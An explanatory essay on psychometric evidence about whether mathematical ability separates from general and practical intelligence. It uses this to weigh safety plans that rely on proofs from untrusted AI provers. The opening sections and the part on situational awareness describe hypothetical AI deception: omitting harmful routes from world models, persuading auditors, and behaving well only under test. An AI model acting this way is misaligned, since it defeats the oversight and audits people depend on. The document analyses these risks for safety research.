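# Human evidence on whether mathematical talent comes apart from general and practical intelligence

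## What is being asked, and what it means for two abilities to come apart

Mathematical talent is the ability to learn, use and create mathematics unusually well. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over how far it is a separate ability and how far it is general intelligence applied to mathematics. General intelligence, or g, is the statistical factor that summarises the positive manifold, the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on nearly all the others. Psychologists still dispute whether g is also a cause of good performance, and whether it is distinct from practical intelligence, the skill of handling everyday and working life, including the knowledge that nobody teaches.

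The question has recently become relevant to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm. Some researchers hope to get useful work out of an AI system they do not trust by having it write mathematical proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of plans and divided it into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof, or at least a numerical bound, that the system meets the specification within that world model. Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller but probably not for an economy, where Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could draft it.

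The plan depends on proofs being harder to find than to check. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a proof as a string of symbols. The number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, which makes finding a proof hard, but the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length. The checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is 300 lines of Python, which a person can read in an afternoon. No system, however intelligent, can get a false theorem past a correct checker, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people can rely on the proof whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it.

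But the checker establishes only that a proof supports a statement, not that the statement describes the real world. Ammann observes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, that people then place their trust mainly in the specifications and assumptions, which they have to read and approve. Suppose the AI that writes the proofs also drafts the world model and explains it to the engineers. If it can plan, it could leave out a route to harm that it means to use later. If it can persuade, it could talk the engineers into accepting the omission. If it can tell an audit from live use, it could draft honestly until the audits stop. A system that could prove theorems but had none of these other abilities would still make mistakes, though it would not deliberately put them where the auditors look least.

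Dalrymple and colleagues describe a prover of this narrow kind. It would interact only with theorem-proving software, add facts to a formal library, and be trained only on mathematics and computer science. They expect it to have little knowledge of the outside world and therefore less scope for seeking power. Yet their recipe for an expert-level prover starts with a general AI system, of a class that may substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. The recipe uses this system to index the whole mathematical literature, then trains large language models to translate and prove what is there. The world model is even harder to keep narrow, since in many applications it has to cover human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of a person would itself be a general AI. They propose instead to list a set of things each person might do and to require a proof that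 holds for all of them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, places the approach at the level of capability where an AI may be able to model and exploit human psychology. A commenter there asked how anyone would write down a set of possible behaviours wide enough to cover that. This is a real difficulty, because very little could be proved for a set that includes "the engineer believes whatever the system tells her".

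ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has put public money into these ideas. Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) made the general case for combining scientific world models with proofs. His *Safeguarded AI* (2024) set out a plan for a "gatekeeper", in which adapted versions of the leading AI models would build world models and search for proofs about another AI before anyone deployed it. ARIA set aside £18 million for one dedicated team to develop these specialised models, but dropped that plan in late 2025 and spent the money on software tools instead. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general models to acquire many of the needed capabilities by default. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. In August 2026 ARIA moved Mathematics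 for Safe AI into a wider funding area, Trust Everything, Everywhere, with no effect on active grants. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts the programme at £59 million, of which £22 million goes to eight projects on proving real software and hardware secure. In this version, fleets of general-purpose agents do the proving. Dalrymple's reason for the change was how fast general models were improving, so the change doesn't show whether anyone could build a specialist model.

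Some writers doubt that a specialist AI would stay specialized. According to this bundling claim, an AI that can do hard formal reasoning will also be able to plan, persuade and understand its situation. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares general reasoning and persuasion to red and blue cars, since anyone who has learned to drive one can also drive the other. Humans are the only well-studied minds that do mathematics, so they are the natural place to look for evidence.

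### Kinds of mathematical ability

"Good at mathematics" covers several activities, and researchers have seldom measured all of them in the same people. Calculation means applying a fixed procedure to numbers, such as multiplying 17 by 24 or finding the weekday of a date in 1912. It is the usual talent of mathematical savants, people whose mathematical skill is far above their general level of functioning. School mathematics adds algebra, geometry and word problems, but pupils have normally met the method before and have to recognise where it applies. Large surveys and entrance examinations test school mathematics, so most statistics on "mathematical ability" describe performance in school mathematics.

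Competition problems give contestants no familiar method to apply. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants work on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. They know that every problem has a solution and that a gifted teenager can find it in that time. A research mathematician doesn't know whether her problem can be solved. She chooses her own questions, may spend years on a statement that turns out to be false, and must convince referees that her result is correct and worthwhile. Some of this work is not mathematics in a narrow sense, so a mathematician's career is not evidence of mathematical talent alone.

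Formal reasoning means deriving conclusions by explicit rules, and it is broader than calculation. A calculator can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4, as Asterisk's *Automating Math* points out, but it cannot check the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. Calculating more decimal places would not help. The proof starts from the assumption that some fraction p/q in lowest terms equals the root, so p² = 2q² and p must be even. Writing p as 2k gives q² = 2k², so q is even as well. The fraction is therefore not in lowest terms, which contradicts the assumption.

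A machine-checkable proof spells out an argument like this in a formal language so that software can check each step against the rules. Asterisk separates interactive theorem provers, which check a proof that someone has written as code, from automated ones, which would produce the proof themselves. The safety plans need the automated kind, in large quantities. Mathematicians ordinarily write for readers who can fill in the gaps, and few of the people psychologists have studied ever wrote a machine-checkable proof. Naming the weekday for a given date, as some savants can, is also very different from verifying an operating system. Evidence about human calculators and schoolchildren therefore bears on an artificial prover only to the extent that different mathematical abilities are correlated.

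### Correlation and the IQ scale

Researchers usually measure how closely two abilities are related with a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. At +1, the two sets of scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, so one score can be predicted exactly from the other. At 0, a straight line through the scores does not help predict one from the other. Squaring r gives the proportion of variance (the average squared distance of scores from their mean) that the two abilities share. A correlation of 0.7 therefore means that 49 per cent of the variance in one ability is associated with differences in the other, but it does not show what causes the association.

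The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is a typical distance from the mean. Test makers set the IQ scale so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. On a bell-shaped curve, about 68 per cent of people score between 85 and 115, about 2 per cent score above 130, and roughly one person in 740 scores above 145. An IQ score records a person's place among other people, not an amount of intelligence, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70.

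People who score 145 on a mathematics test that uses the same scale are three standard deviations above the mean. If the test's correlation with another ability is r, they average 3r standard deviations above the mean on that ability. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.5 standard deviations, or a score of 122.5. Individual scores scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − r²), which here is 13 points.

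| Correlation (r) | Shared variance (r²) | Average on the other ability for people with 145 in mathematics | How many of them fall below 100 on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 113.5 | about 1 in 6 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 122.5 | about 1 in 24 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 131.5 | about 1 in 600 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 140.5 | fewer than 1 in a billion |

These figures assume that the two scores jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, which real data may not do at the extremes. Even so, they show that anecdotes are weak evidence against a correlation. If mathematical and social skill correlated at 0.5, one outstanding mathematician in 24 would still have below-average social skill, and everyone in a large department would know an example.

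### Four senses of "come apart"

The claim that mathematical ability "comes apart" from the rest of intelligence can mean several things. It can mean weak correlation, where knowing people's mathematics scores gives little help in guessing their scores on the other ability. It can mean dissociation, where one ability is high or intact while the other is low or lost. (In a double dissociation, two people each have the ability that the other lacks.) It can also mean separate machinery, where a single mind uses different parts or processes for the two abilities. The safety plans depend on a fourth meaning, separate construction, which is the possibility that a mind built differently from ours could have one ability without the other.

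A person may need one ability to learn another, even if they no longer need it once they have learned. Hearing and composing are an example. Among adults, sharpness of hearing is presumably only weakly correlated with skill at composing. Beethoven wrote his last quartets when he was almost totally deaf, which is a striking dissociation, and the ear is clearly separate from whatever part of the brain arranges four voices. But Beethoven had heard music for decades before he lost his hearing, so this evidence doesn't show whether someone who had never heard a sound could learn to write those quartets.

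A single dissociation proves only that a human being can have that profile, after a human childhood, with a language and with wants of their own. The weaker ability in such cases is often poor rather than absent. An engineer who wants a safe prover needs more than that, because the system has to prove theorems that most people can't and also be too weak at persuasion to mislead the people who audit it.

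A close link between two abilities in people also doesn't rule out building a machine that has only one of them. Pocket calculators would still work even if arithmetic skill and vocabulary size correlated perfectly in people. It is harder to settle what difficult proofs require, because proving and planning are closely related. Dalrymple and colleagues describe both as reasoning over formal models, with theorem provers working on mathematical theories and automated planners on theories of a physical or virtual world. A proof gets from axioms to a theorem by permitted inferences, much as a plan gets from the present state to a goal by permitted actions. On that account, a strong prover might need only knowledge of the world, which is easier to supply than skill, to plan well too.

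### Ability, inclination and situational awareness

A mathematician who avoids office politics may be unable to read her colleagues or may just find the politics dull, and an observer can't tell which from her behavior. Psychologists distinguish maximal performance, what a person can do when trying hard, from typical performance, what the person ordinarily does. Intelligence tests are designed to measure maximal performance, while questionnaires about everyday habits and biographies of shy geniuses mostly record typical performance. To find out whether someone lacks an ability or just doesn't use it, a tester has to give that person a good reason to try.

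The difference between lacking an ability and lacking the inclination to use it matters a great deal for safety, because an inclination can change suddenly. A system that can persuade people but has no interest in doing so will start as soon as persuasion serves one of its goals. If it lacked the ability, it would first have to learn how, even if its goals or instructions changed. Dalrymple and colleagues' narrow prover relies on a lack of ability and knowledge, since nothing in its training would teach it to deal with people beyond stating and proving theorems. Evidence that mathematicians are often uninterested in people would therefore not support that design.

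Situational awareness has two meanings. In research on pilots and other operators, it is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what comes next. For example, a pilot notices that the airspeed is falling, understands that the aircraft is close to a stall, and foresees the loss of height. In AI safety, it is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test or in real use. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the danger of a system that detects features found only in the test environment and behaves well there to defeat the evaluation. Human studies hardly cover this second meaning, because a volunteer who sits an intelligence test already knows that she is a person and that it is a test. A prover could have the second kind of awareness without the first. It would have no surroundings to watch, but the computer science in its training data would include papers on how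 researchers build and test automated provers.

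## How closely mathematical ability follows general intelligence

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) compared examination results, musical skill, common sense and sharpness of the senses. Most writers at the time regarded mathematics as an entirely independent talent, and he concluded nearly the opposite. In a book Spearman cites, the psychiatrist Möbius linked mathematical talent to the development of the upper outer part of the eye socket, especially the left one.

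### Spearman's schoolchildren

Most of Spearman's 123 subjects were children at a village school in Berkshire or boys at a preparatory school that trained pupils for Harrow. He tested their hearing by playing two tones and asking which was higher, narrowing the gap between them until a child got only about eight answers in ten right. He measured common sense by asking the oldest girl in one village group to pick the schoolmate who was sharpest outside school, then the sharpest of the rest, until she had ranked them all. The second-oldest child ranked them separately.

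Spearman's clearest results came from the preparatory school. He had complete hearing results for 33 boys there, and 22 of them took music lessons, so he could compare boys with similar musical practice. Mathematics correlated at 0.70 with classics, 0.67 with French, 0.64 with English, 0.51 with music and 0.45 with telling tones apart. All 15 correlations among the six activities were positive. Classics had the highest correlations with almost everything else, followed by French, then English and mathematics, with telling tones apart and music at the bottom. Spearman proposed that every activity depends partly on one common function, which he called general intelligence, and partly on something specific to itself. In his account, classics ranked highest because it depends most on the common function.

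Measurement errors, such as those caused by a boy's headache on the day of the mathematics paper, make correlations look weaker than they are. Spearman therefore divided each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. (A test's reliability is its correlation with a second measurement of the same thing.) After this correction, mathematics correlated at 0.86 with general intelligence. General intelligence therefore accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in mathematics (0.86 squared), and the remaining 26 per cent was specific to mathematics. The other three school subjects correlated more strongly with general intelligence, at 0.99 for classics, 0.92 for French and 0.90 for English.

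These figures are too precise for the data behind them. The observed correlation of 0.66 between classics and hearing, for example, came from 22 boys and is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.85. In the village school, the correction produced an impossible correlation of 1.01 between general intelligence and general sharpness of the senses. Spearman averaged it with estimates from another formula and concluded that the true value was exactly 1. His correlation of 0.98 between common sense and general intelligence, which would leave hardly any room for a separate practical intelligence, depends on what two children thought of their schoolmates. His lasting contributions were the positive correlations, which later researchers have repeatedly found, and the idea of explaining them with a common factor.

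### Extracting a general factor

Suppose that a thousand people take four tests and that their scores correlate as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Algebra | Vocabulary | Shape puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | – | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Vocabulary | 0.48 | – | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.40 | 0.30 | – | 0.20 |
| Digit memory | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | – |

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce such a table. A test's correlation with a factor is its loading on that factor. If only one factor links the tests, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. The square of algebra's loading is then its correlation with vocabulary times its correlation with shape puzzles, divided by the correlation between vocabulary and shape puzzles: 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. Algebra's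 loading is therefore 0.8. Dividing algebra's correlation with each of the other tests by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.6 for vocabulary, 0.5 for shape puzzles and 0.4 for digit memory.

Two of the correlations were not used to find these loadings, so they can serve as a check. Vocabulary and digit memory should correlate at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and shape puzzles and digit memory at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Both values match the table. Real tables never fit this well, so a computer searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the correlations at once.

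Squaring the loadings shows that the factor accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in algebra, 36 per cent in vocabulary, 25 per cent in shape puzzles and 16 per cent in digit memory, an average of 35 per cent. Part of the remaining 36 per cent of the variance in algebra is measurement error. If two versions of the algebra test correlate at 0.90, then 10 per cent of the variance is error and 26 per cent reflects reliable differences between people that the other three tests don't measure.

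If a fifth test, mental arithmetic, has a loading of 0.7, it should correlate with algebra at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 if general intelligence is the only factor they share. If the actual correlation is 0.70, people who are good at algebra tend to be good at arithmetic for some other reason as well. Psychologists then add a group factor, which links only some of the tests. Spearman found the same pattern in languages, where what his two Latin papers shared overlapped by only 74 per cent with what his two French papers shared. Numerical tests form such a group. According to *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, tests with numerical content correlate more strongly with each other even when they require different mental operations.

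The calculation does not identify the factor with anything in the brain. The table could result from one cause that affects every test or from many causes that each affect a few.

### Modern figures and Carroll's hierarchy

*Pathfinder* (Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 460 datasets in which the average correlation between different mental tests was about 0.30 and a general factor accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance. That percentage slightly overstates the general factor's share because it comes from the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, including variance that belongs to single tests. In the invented table, the first principal component accounts for 50 per cent of the variance and the common factor for 35. The component would account for 25 per cent even if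 the four tests had nothing in common. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.30, a common factor would account for 30 per cent. So g is the largest single source of differences in test scores, but it accounts for less than half of the variance.

The American psychologist John Carroll did most to organise the rest. For his book *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), he reanalysed hundreds of datasets. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that they date from 1925 to 1987 and come from the United States, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Argentina and more than a dozen other countries. Carroll arranged abilities in three levels, which *Giftedness* describes as more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle, and g at the top. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge, and crystallized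 intelligence, which consists largely of acquired knowledge and verbal skill.

Mathematics appears in two places in this scheme. Quantitative reasoning, a narrow ability within fluid intelligence, means finding and applying rules that involve numbers, for example to continue the series 2, 4, 6. Quantitative knowledge is the mathematics a person has learned, such as how to add fractions or solve an equation. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Relation Between Fluid Intelligence and Reading/Mathematics*, explain that Carroll put such school learning under crystallized intelligence, whereas the later Cattell–Horn–Carroll model makes quantitative knowledge a broad ability of its own. Anyone who writes a proof needs both, because she has to know the relevant theorems and see how to combine them.

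Carroll and John Horn agreed less than the later model's joint name suggests. McGrew, who worked with both men, recalls in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that a test developer proposed the name in 1999 for convenience and that both came to dislike it. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction that corresponded to no real ability. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects how fast and efficiently a person processes information, though he conceded that it might be a "mathematical artifact". A broad mathematical ability is compatible with either view. Carroll put g above the broad abilities in his hierarchy because they correlate with one another.

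### Mathematics and g in large samples

Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children for five years. They extracted g from reasoning tests the children took at 11 and compared it with their results in GCSEs, the national examinations at 16. Differences in g explained 58.6 per cent of the variance in mathematics, 48 per cent in English and 18.1 per cent in art and design. The figure for mathematics was the highest of the 25 subjects and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. Spearman had found mathematics to be the least general school subject, but his sample was only 22, so the later study is a much better guide.

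Peng and colleagues found a much lower average correlation, 0.41, between mathematics and fluid intelligence across 680 studies with more than 370,000 participants. But they counted only tests of nonverbal reasoning, such as choosing the missing piece of a pattern, because in their view intelligence tests with verbal and numerical questions partly measure school learning and so correlate more highly with school results. They give Deary and colleagues' study as an example. A child who practises fractions may do better on both the number questions in an intelligence test and the mathematics examination.

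Measurement accounts for more of the gap. Deary and colleagues estimated g from several tests, which reduces random error, while many of the studies in the meta-analysis used only one. If the reasoning tests had a reliability of 0.80 and the mathematics tests 0.85, Spearman's correction would raise 0.41 to about 0.50. The meta-analysis also includes young children recognising numbers and doing simple sums. Peng and colleagues found weaker correlations for basic skills than for complex ones, and for younger people than for older ones. The two figures measure different relationships, so neither is simply wrong. The correlation of 0.77 is between examination mathematics and a broad g that already includes some reasoning with numbers, while 0.41 is between mathematics of all levels and skill at visual puzzles.

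Peng and colleagues also found that children's fluid intelligence predicted their later skill in mathematics, after controlling for their initial skill. But skill in mathematics predicted later fluid intelligence too, so some of the correlation may develop as children learn. This could help explain why mental abilities correlate at all.

Differences in g leave 41.4 per cent of the variance in GCSE mathematics unexplained. On the IQ scale, the mathematics results of children with exactly the same g would still have a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. Some of this variance is error, since a pupil who took a different paper on another day would get a somewhat different mark. If the examination had a reliability of 0.90, about 31 per cent would be left. That remainder is not all mathematical talent either. Girls did better than boys in every subject except physics, although they had no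 advantage in g, which suggests that examination results also depend on things like effort, interest and teaching.

### The link between mathematics and music

*Are Mathematical and Musical Abilities Related Beyond Intelligence?* (Meier, Spitzley and colleagues, 2026) estimated the remainder in a different way and checked whether g accounts for the old association between mathematics and music. The study tested 170 adults aged 18 to 39 in Austria and Britain. It recruited mathematicians, physicists and engineers, musicians, and people in neither field to get a wide range of both abilities.

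Participants took three kinds of mathematics test. They compared numbers and groups of dots as fast as they could, then did as many one-digit multiplications as possible in 90 seconds and two-digit subtractions in 120. For the third, they had 15 minutes to solve 31 problems in secondary-school mathematics, such as algebra, geometry and logarithms. In the music tests, they listened for a beep that was off the beat, a singer who was out of tune and a melody with one changed note. In the intelligence test, they found word pairs, continued number series and rotated cubes in their heads.

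Meier and colleagues used the three mathematics tests to estimate a single latent ability, which is what the tests measure in common, excluding each test's random error. They estimated musical ability the same way, and the two latent abilities correlated at 0.41. Once the model included intelligence, the correlation between the parts that intelligence did not explain was 0.21 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.081). Intelligence explained 57 per cent of the variance in mathematical ability and 17 per cent in musical ability. The square roots of these shares, 0.75 and 0.41, are the correlations of the two abilities with intelligence, and their product is 0.31. By this estimate, intelligence accounts for about three-quarters of the original 0.41 correlation between mathematical and musical ability.

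The correlation fell by half, from 0.41 to 0.21, though Hedrih (2026) reported in *General intelligence explains the link between math and music skills* that the link had shrunk to almost nothing. A study of 170 people can easily miss a correlation as small as 0.21. In a further analysis that also allowed for training and interest, musical ability still explained an extra 2 per cent of the variance in mathematical ability, and mathematical ability an extra 4 per cent of the variance in musical ability. Meier and colleagues conclude that the two abilities probably have something in common besides intelligence, though not much.

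The musical tests also weaken Spearman's claim that hearing is almost a pure measure of intelligence. He reported a corrected correlation of 0.94 between intelligence and the ability to tell tones apart. In the 2026 study, intelligence correlated at only 0.27 with noticing that a singer was out of tune, and its correlation with noticing a misplaced beat was too small to distinguish from zero. Measurement error could not explain a difference that large.

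Intelligence left 43 per cent of the differences in latent mathematical ability unexplained. This is one of the more direct measures of what remains after g, because estimating a latent ability removes the random error of the mathematics tests. But the intelligence score had its own errors, which would make the remainder look too large, and it included number series, which would make the remainder look too small. The deliberate mix of mathematicians and musicians also differs from the general population. Part of the remainder reflects experience, since people with more mathematical training and interest did better at a given level of intelligence. A fair estimate from all these studies is that between a quarter and two-fifths of reliable differences in mathematical ability are independent of g.

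The correlations between single tests were weaker still. Arithmetic correlated at 0.58 with continuing number series but at only 0.18 with finding related words, so a person's arithmetic score is a very poor guide to their skill with words.

### What to expect of an outstanding mathematician

Spearman mentioned that the best musician at the preparatory school was far from the top intellectually. He didn't think the boy contradicted his theory, because a correlation can also be used to estimate how common such exceptions should be. The correlation between mathematical ability and general intelligence can be used in the same way to estimate how many talented mathematicians should be far from the top intellectually.

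If a second ability correlates with mathematical ability at 0.5, people three standard deviations above the mean in mathematics average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in the second ability, with a standard deviation of 0.87 around that average. If both abilities follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 4 per cent of these people are below the population mean in the second ability. About 28 per cent are at least two standard deviations above it, since that threshold is 0.5 above the group's average, or 0.5 / 0.87 = 0.58 of this group's standard deviation.

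| Correlation of mathematics with the second ability | Chance of being below average in it | Chance of being at least 2 standard deviations above average in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 8% |
| 0 (the same as people at large) | 50% | 2.3% |

At a correlation of 0.5, an outstanding mathematician is 12 times as likely as anyone else to be outstanding in the second ability. Most outstanding mathematicians would still not be outstanding in it, but very few would be below average. Even so, in a country with ten million adults, about 13,500 would be at least three standard deviations above the mean in mathematics, and roughly 400 of those would be below average in the second ability.

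Which row applies depends on the second ability. If it is g, Deary and colleagues' correlation of 0.77 belongs above the top row. About two-thirds of people with a mathematics score equivalent to 145 would then have an IQ above 130, and only about one in 6,000 would have an IQ below 100. Mathematics is usually less closely linked to a more specific skill, because part of that skill is also independent of g. If a skill correlates at 0.3 with g and has no other connection with mathematics, its correlation with mathematics is 0.77 × 0.3 = 0.23, calculated in the same way as with the loadings in the invented table. About a quarter of outstanding mathematicians would then be below average in that skill. The figures also assume that correlations stay the same at the top of the range, but some studies find weaker ones among very able people.

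### Developmental dyscalculia

People with developmental dyscalculia have the opposite profile. They have a lasting difficulty in learning arithmetic that neither low intelligence nor poor schooling explains. Gross-Tsur, Manor and Shalev (1996), in *Developmental dyscalculia*, looked for it in 3,029 Israeli schoolchildren and put its prevalence at 6.5 per cent. The 140 children they studied closely had IQs between 80 and 129, with an average of 98. Of these children, 26 per cent had symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and 17 per cent had dyslexia. Most other surveys put the prevalence of dyscalculia between 3 and 7 per cent, depending on how poor a child's arithmetic has to be to count and how the researchers define normal intelligence.

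Mathematical difficulties could affect several per cent of people through ordinary variation in ability, without a separate disorder. If mathematics and g follow a bell-shaped distribution and correlate at 0.77, nearly 3 per cent of people will have a mathematics score in the lowest 7 per cent and an IQ above 80. People who fail at tasks that almost everyone else finds trivial are stronger evidence for a specific problem.

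In *The Mathematical Brain* (1999), the British neuropsychologist Brian Butterworth describes a man he calls Charles, who had a university degree but still used his fingers for simple sums. Charles had to count two or three dots on a screen, which most people can recognize at a glance. He was also slow to say which of two digits was larger. Most people answer faster when the digits are far apart, such as 2 and 9, than when they are close together, such as 8 and 9. Charles was slower when they were far apart, apparently because he was counting from one to the other.

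Charles's degree shows that a person can succeed at university with hardly any sense of the size of numbers. His case is weaker evidence about formal reasoning, since following a proof often requires no arithmetic. Even in Meier and colleagues' sample, the tests of basic number skills, arithmetic and secondary-school mathematics correlated with one another at only 0.35 to 0.52.

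## Why mental abilities correlate

Psychologists agree that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, but they disagree about why. The reason matters to anyone who hopes to build a machine that only proves theorems. If mathematical and planning ability correlate because both draw on one capacity, a machine with enough of that capacity for hard proofs might also plan well. But if they correlate because children use each ability to learn the other, a machine that learns differently might acquire only one.

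### g as a common cause

The oldest explanation is that g is a real property of a person. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, describe it as a stable trait that can't be observed directly but causes test scores. Someone with a lot of g therefore tends to do well on every test, and a test's loading on the general factor measures how strongly scores on it depend on g.

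Spearman thought of this property as mental energy. Later candidates include processing speed, brain size and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). None of these is generally accepted as the single cause. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) favour a different explanation but accept that there is ample evidence that such factors play a major role in intelligence.

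A common cause would be the best support for the bundling claim, but how strong that support is depends on the cause. If g is something like speed, a very fast machine would still have to learn about people. If g is a reasoning skill that people use for proving, planning and persuading, an engineer could not build a theorem prover without it.

### Sampling of many small elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations don't require a common cause. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, or "bonds", and that each test uses some of them. Two tests correlate because they use some of the same elements, even if no element affects every test.

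Suppose there are 1,000 elements and each test uses 300 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 90. If every element contributes equally to the score, the correlation between the tests is 90/300 = 0.30, which is about the average for real mental tests. A test that uses a proportion p of the elements has a loading of √p on the general factor. The invented table of four tests would be the same if algebra used 64 per cent of the elements, vocabulary 36, shape puzzles 25 and digit memory 16. In that case the general factor would reflect the overall quality of a person's elements, and nothing in the brain would correspond to it.

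Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although they should use few elements. Searching a display and searching memory seem unrelated but correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare the rest, whereas losing widely shared elements should weaken many abilities at once. These are good objections if each test uses a random set of elements, but they are weaker if the elements come in groups, because damage could then remove a group that few other abilities use.

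On Thomson's account, an engineer could build one ability alone by supplying only the elements it uses. If mathematics used 64 per cent of all elements, drawn at random, a machine built for mathematics would also have about 64 per cent of the elements used in planning, whether or not the engineer wanted it to plan. How well it could plan would depend on whether planning gets gradually worse as elements go missing or fails altogether without a crucial one. Thomson's scores are simple sums, so they allow only for gradual decline.

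### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues propose that mental abilities correlate because they help one another develop, a process they call mutualism. A better short-term memory, for example, helps a child work out better strategies, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. Similarly, biologists may find that lakes with cleaner water also have more plants and more kinds of fish. They don't need a hidden quantity of lake quality to explain this, because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another.

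They adapt an equation that biologists use for populations of interacting species. For each ability i, the speed of growth is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ(xᵢ/Kᵢ) × Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the ability's level, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the ceiling it would reach alone, which depends mainly on biological limits. The first part of the equation describes growth without help, which speeds up at first and then slows as the ability nears its ceiling. The second part adds the help from each of the other abilities, which is that ability's current level, xⱼ, multiplied by a weight, Mᵢⱼ, for how much it helps. Growth stops when the ability's level equals its own ceiling plus all the help it receives.

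Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. In the first two simulations, they drew the ceiling for each ability independently. When the abilities did not help one another, their final levels were uncorrelated. When each ability helped every other with a weight of 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single general factor fitted them well. A third simulation represented a common cause, with correlated ceilings and no help between abilities. Its results looked almost identical to those of the second, so factor analysis could not have distinguished mutual help from a common cause.

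The ceilings in the simulation averaged 3. An ability with that ceiling would stop at 3 if it grew alone, but sixteen such abilities that boost one another's growth all reach 12, because 3 + (15 × 0.05 × 12) = 12. If one person's ceiling for language is a point higher, that person's language ends up 1.14 points higher and each of the other fifteen abilities 0.19 points higher. Many such small advantages produce the positive manifold.

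Evidence for this kind of help comes from studies that tested the same people more than once. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning with visual patterns, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than either a common factor or investment theory, in which reasoning builds knowledge. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, repeated the result with 227 children aged 6 to 8. Peng and colleagues' finding that mathematics and fluid intelligence predict each other's later level fits the same pattern. But none of this evidence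 is experimental. A good school could give a child a large vocabulary now and faster progress in reasoning later, even if neither ability helped the other.

The model has other weak points. Van der Maas and colleagues chose the weight of 0.05 arbitrarily instead of estimating it from children's development. Their model reproduces the old finding that tests in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18, but so does their simulation of a common cause. Tests with high g loadings tend to show stronger genetic influence. To explain this, they had to add weak correlations between the genetic influences on the ceilings, which amounts to a small common cause.

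Mutualism is the account least favourable to the bundling claim. In the simulation, an ability that gets no help from others reaches only a quarter of its normal level, but a builder who could raise its ceiling from 3 to 12 would get the full ability without that help. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* also points out that the links between abilities may be weak, one-sided or missing, so proof and persuasion might give each other very little direct help even in people.

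### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, revived the idea of sampling but divided the elements into general and specific processes. General processes control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Specific processes handle one kind of material, such as numbers, words or shapes. Burgoyne (2022) explains that all tests correlate because they draw on the same pool of general processes. Only tests of the same ability also share specific processes, which is why numerical tests correlate especially strongly with one another.

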